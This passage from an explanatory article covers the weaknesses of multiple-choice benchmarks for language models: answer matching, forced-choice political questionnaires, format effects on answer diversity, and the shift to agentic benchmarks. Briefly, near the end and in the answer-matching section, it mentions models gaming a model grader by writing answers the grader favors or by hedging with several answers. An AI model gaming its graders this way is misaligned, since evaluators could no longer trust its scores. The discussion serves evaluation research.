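| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% | 75.7% |

A user couldn't tell from GPT-5-mini's score of 97.5% on the original questions that the model sometimes accepts a wrong answer when the right one is missing.

### Proposed repairs

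Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, make a broader case against the format. Choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills, and models are often inconsistent between them. Some subjects are also poorly suited to a single correct answer. In one study of common-sense questions, people rated a "wrong" option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. The format is also far more common in tests than in use. Multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, but Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of a large sample of ChatGPT requests asked the model to judge or compare given answers.

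Two newly proposed formats are borrowed from education. In the first, the model answers without seeing any options. In the second, it chooses an option and justifies it, and the evaluator grades both the choice and the justification. In one example, the question is what heat, light and sound are forms of. A model that picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy has shown that it knows the answer, and an evaluator could give it partial credit.

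For tests that keep multiple choice, one suggestion is to use scoring that discourages guessing. With four options, if each wrong answer loses a third of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average, because ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. But a model that has ruled out two wrong options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing between the other two.

They also recommend having the same source write the right and wrong options, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. They use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong probably has a faulty answer key.

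However, repairs can introduce new faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks for leaked questions, clues in the options and writing errors. Writing errors tended to lower accuracy and changed rankings by more than chance would. Earlier attempts to make benchmarks harder with machine-written options lowered scores as intended, but also added implausible options and questions with several right answers.

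### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues tested the first of these alternatives, in which the model gets only the question. A second language model then compares the reply with the reference answer, much as the grader for Humanity's Last Exam does. They call this answer matching. The second model doesn't have to work out the answer itself, so its task is much easier than judging a reply without a reference.

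The method was tested on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose free-form answers can be checked by a program. Each method in the table was used to identify which problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve. Scott's $\pi$ measures how closely the results agree with the program's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement ($\pi$) |
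|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, with no options shown | 0.07 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matchers graded the same replies that the program had checked, while the multiple-choice results came from new replies, which would vary a little even if both tests measured the same skill. But random variation should produce errors in both directions, and about 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice gave credit for problems the model had failed in free text.

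MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in words, so Chandak and colleagues graded about 800 free-form replies to each benchmark by hand. When recent language models judged whether a reply matched the reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring again agreed with the graders much less.

The rankings of the 17 models also changed when they had to answer without options. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best models reached only 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show how much current models could still improve.

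Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even when a large model did the matching. The tested models wrote shorter replies without options. With options, they often solved the problem first, got a result that wasn't listed, and then tried again or went through the options one by one.

The main drawback of removing the options is that many questions don't work without them. Some, such as "Which of the following is correct?", refer to the options directly, and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues kept 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and removed more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions they considered. Law, history and psychology lost the most, so the shorter test covers a narrower range of knowledge. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague replies or several answers at once, and model graders make errors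 too.

### Opinions pressed into a letter

Researchers also give models questionnaires about values and politics, where no option is correct. These questionnaires can only measure what the model would say, and forcing it to choose an option can change its answer.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models pushed the models to pick an option.

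Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the statements and options without insisting on a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked a single option, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that the test would count as invalid:

- 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion.
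- 63% gave arguments for both sides.
- 22% gave arguments for one side.
- 6% refused to answer.

Most of the "invalid" replies had content, but a parse rate would have counted them only as failures. A neutral option wouldn't have captured them either, because they were too varied.

A forced choice discards a model's reservations and records only a position. Suppose one model gives good arguments on both sides of a tax question and favours "agree" by 51% to 49%, while another agrees without reservation. If they must reply with one word at temperature 0, both will answer "agree" every time. The scoring is perfectly reliable, but it can't distinguish an ambivalent model from a committed one. It also hides refusals, even though a refusal may be what users would actually get.

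The researchers then compared forced choices with open writing. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for example, a blog post that took a clear stance on each statement, and had GPT-4 classify the stance. Its labels matched human readings in at least 99% of a sample of 200 replies. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in open writing. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format made agreement more likely.

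Open-ended answers also depend on how the prompt is worded, so they don't reveal a model's "true" opinion. Rewording the open prompt made GPT-3.5 switch sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in multiple choice. The open prompts also changed the situation as well as the answer format, so the fixed options may not explain all of the difference. Röttger and colleagues sensibly recommend testing models in the situations that prompted the concern and limiting any claims to those situations. For example, the test should ask for essays if people worry about slanted essays, while a forced choice is appropriate if the real task also requires one.

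Researchers still use questionnaires for practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed options miss the richness of open answers, but defends them because they make large comparisons consistent and manageable. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This agreement makes the result more dependable for questionnaires, to which the study limits its claims, but doesn't show that the same lean would appear in an essay.

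Evaluators can also let models answer freely and have a program assign each reply to an option. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, trained small language models to do this on three datasets. To their surprise, the best one did worse than simple rules that looked for the option's text in the reply. But xFinder beat regular expressions on knowledge tests, so evaluators should compare both methods on the questionnaire they are using. Neither method can identify a choice in a reply that argues for both sides.

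### Does a format narrow the range of answers?

A format can also change which answer a model gives when many are acceptable. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used 31 prompts such as "Name a tree." In one version the model had to reply with one word, and in the other with a JSON field containing one word.

When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64% with JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Over all 31 prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each answer was, given the other models' answers. An answer that the other models give with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, which means the typical probability rose from about 29% to 33%. Only six of the 44 models individually changed by a statistically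 significant amount, and all six became more conventional. Enforcing JSON with constrained decoding made almost no further difference.

This finding applies only weakly to lettered knowledge tests. Parikh didn't test lettered options, and notes that a narrower range does no harm when only one value is correct. The effect also varies by format. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON, two other data formats had no significant effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made the answers more varied. A plain "Answer: D" line could have any of these effects. The risk is greater in opinion surveys, where a shift towards the most common answer would look like agreement between models, but this needs to be tested separately.

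### What the main tests measure now

Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. Saturation is a likely reason. In September, the top three models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond page were within 0.75 points of each other, or about one and a half questions.

None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index is a conventional multiple-choice test, although one is drawn from Humanity's Last Exam, which includes some lettered questions. Tasks in which the model uses tools, edits code or produces files make up 60% of the score. In one of these tests, models work through business projects with source files such as spreadsheets and emails. The rest of the score comes from written answers, calculations and short programs. Artificial Analysis still runs two multiple-choice tests outside the index, one in 16 languages and one with pictures.

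The new tests are closer to what people use models for, but they are harder to run and repeat. The business test has 91 tasks and allows up to 500 steps on each, while one run of GPQA Diamond takes 198 replies. The business test also uses panels of language models as judges, and Artificial Analysis replaced one of those panels in September. A multiple-choice test needs no judge, so anyone with the replies, the answer key and the parser can compute the same score years later.

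Multiple choice is still worth keeping for some purposes. It is easy to score and suits repeated checks during a model's development. It also covers questions in law or history that don't work as free-answer questions. Balepur and colleagues criticize the format but would keep it for reading comprehension and for tasks that involve comparing answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest also using it to check tests graded by models, because a lettered test is much harder to game by appealing to a grader's preferences. A model that does well only when another model grades it may have learned to write answers that the grader favors.
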